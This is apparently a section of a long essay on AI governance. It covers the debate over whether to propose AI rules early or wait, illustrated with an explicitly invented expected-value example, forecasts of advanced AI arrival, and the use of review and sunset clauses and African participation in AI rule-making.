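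Flynn allowed a few exceptions. Governments could safely fund safety research, commit themselves to the common good and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint international research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, doubted that detailed proposals of this kind were safe. He thought a big new project might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise developers that agreed to inspections. Flynn advised most readers to build skills and find positions of influence so that they could act quickly once the right direction became clear.

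In a comment on Flynn's post, Levanoff, who claimed an inside view of American policymaking, argued that waiting could do more harm than a mediocre recommendation. Levanoff thought AI strategy was so complicated that confidence would always be fairly low, and that other people, most of them less careful, would meanwhile press for the policies they wanted. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and Washington think tanks were starting AI programmes. Levanoff expected people who got involved early to gain influence that would outlast any particular proposal, and to have a chance to present AI to officials as a question of safety before others presented it as one of military advantage. People could also learn from early mistakes that were reversible, though Levanoff admitted that nobody may know in advance which mistakes are reversible.

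Levanoff was right that governments would not wait, as the hundreds of national AI initiatives by 2021 showed. Events have given less support to the hope about framing, since Britain and the United States have both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Flynn's worry has some support too. European legislators corrected the main omission in the 2021 proposal before it became law, but kept its assumption that a company's duties begin when it puts a product on the market. Flynn has since labelled his post "no longer endorsed".

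The two were closer than they seemed, because both wanted careful people in influential positions. They disagreed about whether such people can gain influence without recommending anything. An official who asks an adviser what to do this year will probably stop asking if the answer is always to wait.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a group can campaign for a rule now or wait until AI is more advanced. Having a good rule in place when advanced AI arrives is worth 10, and having a bad one is worth −10. A rule written now has a 0.6 chance of being good and a 0.5 chance of lasting, so its expected value is

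0.5 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 1.

People will know more later, so a later rule has a 0.8 chance of being good. It also doesn't have to last as long, and the example assumes that it lasts long enough. But the group will have influence at that point only with probability *q*, and if it has none, the example counts the result as zero. Waiting is then worth

*q* × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 6*q*.

With these numbers, the two options are equal when *q* = 1/6, so the group should wait if it expects a better than one-in-six chance of being heard later.

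The early rule does badly because a 0.6 chance of being good is not much better than even. If the chance were 0.7, the rule would be worth 2, and the group should wait only if *q* were above 1/3. If it were 0.5, the rule would be worth nothing however long it lasted. At 0.4, a longer-lasting rule would do more damage.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. For instance, a group that acts early may get another chance if its rule lapses. That makes acting early worth 1 + 3*q*, which is better than waiting unless *q* is above 1/3.

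Acting early may also change *q*. Levanoff expected it to increase a group's later influence, while Habryka feared that campaigning for a bad weapons treaty would reduce it. If a group would have a 0.4 chance of influence by waiting, then waiting is worth 2.4. Acting early is worth 2.5 if it raises that chance to 0.5, but only 1.9 if it lowers the chance to 0.3. So a modest effect on the group's reputation can matter more than the rule itself.

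Counting the result as zero when the group has no influence also makes waiting look better than it is, because someone else will probably write a rule. If other people's rules are worth −2 on average and apply whenever the group has no rule in force, the point of indifference rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

The most serious omission may be the chance that bad rules last longer than good ones. A company that profits from a weak rule will defend it, and rivals will press each other to abandon a costly one. If good early rules had a 0.4 chance of lasting and bad ones a 0.6 chance, the early rule would have an expected value of zero. The example also ignores any good or harm the rule does before advanced AI arrives, which is what people like Crawford care about most.

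Britain has come closest to following Flynn's advice, building its AI Security Institute before passing any law on frontier AI. That should improve its chance of acting well later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the strong temptation to delay regulation until the path of AI is clearer, and warns that serious harm may come before any protection is in place. *q* could also be lower than Britain hoped, because companies could stop giving the institute access to their models.

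### Significance, persistence and contingency

The example credits the group with everything a good rule achieves, even if somebody else would soon have written the same rule. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) helps to correct this by treating the value of a decision as the product of three factors. Significance is the average value of a state of affairs per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much of its value depends on the decision, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

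Suppose a rule is worth 3 units a year and lasts 20 years, for a total of 60. If others would have adopted the same rule five years later, the early decision adds only five of those 20 years. Its contingency is a quarter, so its value is 15.

How long a decision lasts is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of its importance. The 1985 paragraph on germline changes lasted 34 years, but its contingency was probably close to zero because Congress and the FDA were also obstacles to such changes. Suppose the EU's chapter on general-purpose models lasts 15 years, and legislators would eventually have passed the same chapter without a bill already open. The open bill probably saved them a year and a half, so it accounts for about a tenth of the chapter's value. The permanent seats on the Security Council rate highly on all three questions, though people disagree about whether their significance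 is positive or negative.

Contingency creates a problem for Flynn's exceptions. The safest recommendations are those that almost everyone accepts, but these are also the most likely to succeed without any one person's help. A contested choice is easier to influence, but disagreement among informed people is a reason to doubt one's own judgement. Neglected questions can avoid this problem, because a choice can matter and have an obviously better answer while hardly anyone is working on it. Funding for AI safety research was arguably in this position in 2017.

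### Shorter forecasts

How long an early choice has to last depends on when advanced AI arrives. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2018) reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. On that forecast, a principle written in 2019 would need to last roughly four decades.

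Many forecasts now give much earlier dates for advanced AI. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is partly a message to investors and recruits.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. The definition is demanding, since the AI must do better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has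 said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

To see what difference these dates make, suppose that a rule has a 5% chance of lapsing each year. That number is invented too.

| Rule written | Advanced AI arrives | Years the rule must last | Chance that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2061 | 42 | 12% |
| 2019 | 2032 | 13 | 51% |
| 2026 | 2050 | 24 | 29% |
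| 2026 | 2032 | 6 | 74% |
| 2026 | 2028 | 2 | 90% |

If the faster forecasts are right, choices are much more likely to last until advanced AI arrives, even those made in 2019. Waiting also becomes less attractive because there is less time to learn. For the group deciding whether to campaign now, the early rule's chance of lasting rises from 0.5 to 0.74 if advanced AI arrives in 2032. If a later rule then has only a 0.7 chance of being good, waiting is worth 4*q*, and the value of *q* at which the group is indifferent rises from 1/6 to 0.37.

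If the short forecasts are right, though, AI governance will be harder to steer. People will have less time to notice a mistake and persuade a legislature to correct it, and a government in a hurry may accept whatever draft is available. Some choices also won't last even six years. A promise that a company made in late 2026 and kept for 29 months, as long as Anthropic kept its pause pledge, would end more than three years before October 2032.

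The bridging claim also matters much less if advanced AI is only two years away. A frontier rule written in 2026 would then apply to advanced AI almost directly, and we wouldn't need path dependence to explain why it matters. The claim matters most if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, but a rule is also least likely to last in that case.

### Review clauses and sunset dates

Collingridge's advice suggests making early rules easy to correct, but the benefit depends on whether reviewers can tell good rules from bad ones. In the example with invented numbers, suppose a review removes half the bad early rules that would have lasted and keeps all the good ones. The value of acting early then doubles from 1 to 2, the same as if every rule were certain to last. If the review instead removes half the surviving rules regardless of quality, the value falls to 0.5.

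Some frontier AI laws already require reviews. The National Law Review reports that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which companies the state's law covers every year. The department can recommend changes but cannot make them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated July, would give the reviewer more power. An under secretary of commerce would review the requirements for companies' safety frameworks at least once a year and the thresholds for coverage at least every two years. The official would also have to revoke an independent auditor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. But the official could only raise the thresholds, including the one of 10^26 training operations, which would reduce the number of models covered. As training becomes more efficient, keeping up with the risk might require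 lowering that threshold to cover more models.

Legislators could avoid part of this problem by regulating something that goes out of date more slowly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes Matthijs Maas's argument that rules should focus on AI capabilities, because bans on particular techniques often catch harmless uses as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours regulating the companies that build frontier models instead of the models. It adds that a quite different regime may be appropriate after the transition to advanced AI, so people who write frontier rules should perhaps expect them to be temporary.

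A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan announced a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of its major provisions would expire after three years, including the transparency duties, the legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a ban on some state laws about AI development. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, usually distrusts new regulation, but it worried that the country would build a complex system and then let it lapse. Independent audits would begin only a year after the bill passed, so auditors would work for about two years before the rules expired.

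There is little evidence on how well sunset clauses work. Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) noted that scholars often praise temporary laws as a way to experiment, but that few had studied how legislatures use them. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, compared American states and found that sunsets work best when legislators might really let a law expire and must actively choose to renew it. Otherwise the dates become symbolic. This finding makes Cato's worry harder to answer, because a credible threat of expiry would also discourage specialists from joining a new agency and companies from investing in compliance.

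The June draft would at least give both sides a reason to seek renewal, since companies would want to keep the limits on state laws and safety advocates would want to keep the transparency duties. But if legislators considered the two separately, the side with more influence in 2029 could renew its own provisions and let the other side's lapse.

Ranchordás (2015) also recommended "sunrise clauses", which set legal limits in advance and bring them into force later. Developers get time to adjust, and legislators can agree on a rule before anyone has a product to defend. A government could use one to require strict security once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But companies can use the interval to lobby for a delay, and they sometimes get one, as with the EU's high-risk rules.

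### Who is bound by early choices

A review clause helps people who can take part in the review. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, argue that countries are now building the institutions for advanced AI largely without African governments, which may find it hard to change the arrangements later. Only one African country belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan also cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere are unreliable in African settings, partly because of the variety of languages. They warn of "governance dependency", in which rules made abroad shape the AI that Africans use without reflecting African priorities.

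African governments have paid little attention to this themselves. Iluobe and Selvan rated 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of about a dozen countries and the African Union. Every strategy heavily emphasized economic development. The risks discussed in the documents were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias and job losses, with little about frontier systems or the concentration of power. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and public documents are an uncertain guide to what a government will do. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium-high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low.

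One explanation is that a government without enough hospitals or electricity is right to leave distant risks to richer countries. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but reply that disinformation and surveillance are already problems and that dependence on foreign rules is already growing. Their argument is also harder to make for frontier rules that protect everyone. If European or Californian law stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, people in Nairobi benefit even if they had no say in the law. Exclusion matters more for rules that divide burdens and benefits, such as rules on who may use a powerful model and which languages companies must test it in.

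Collingridge wanted people who are usually left out of decisions about technology to have a say in them. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could gain real influence against more powerful ones. African states are better placed at the UN, where they have more than a quarter of the votes in the General Assembly, which created the scientific panel on AI. But the panel can only report on the evidence. Its first members serve until 2029, and on the fastest forecasts the first weakly general systems will arrive before then.
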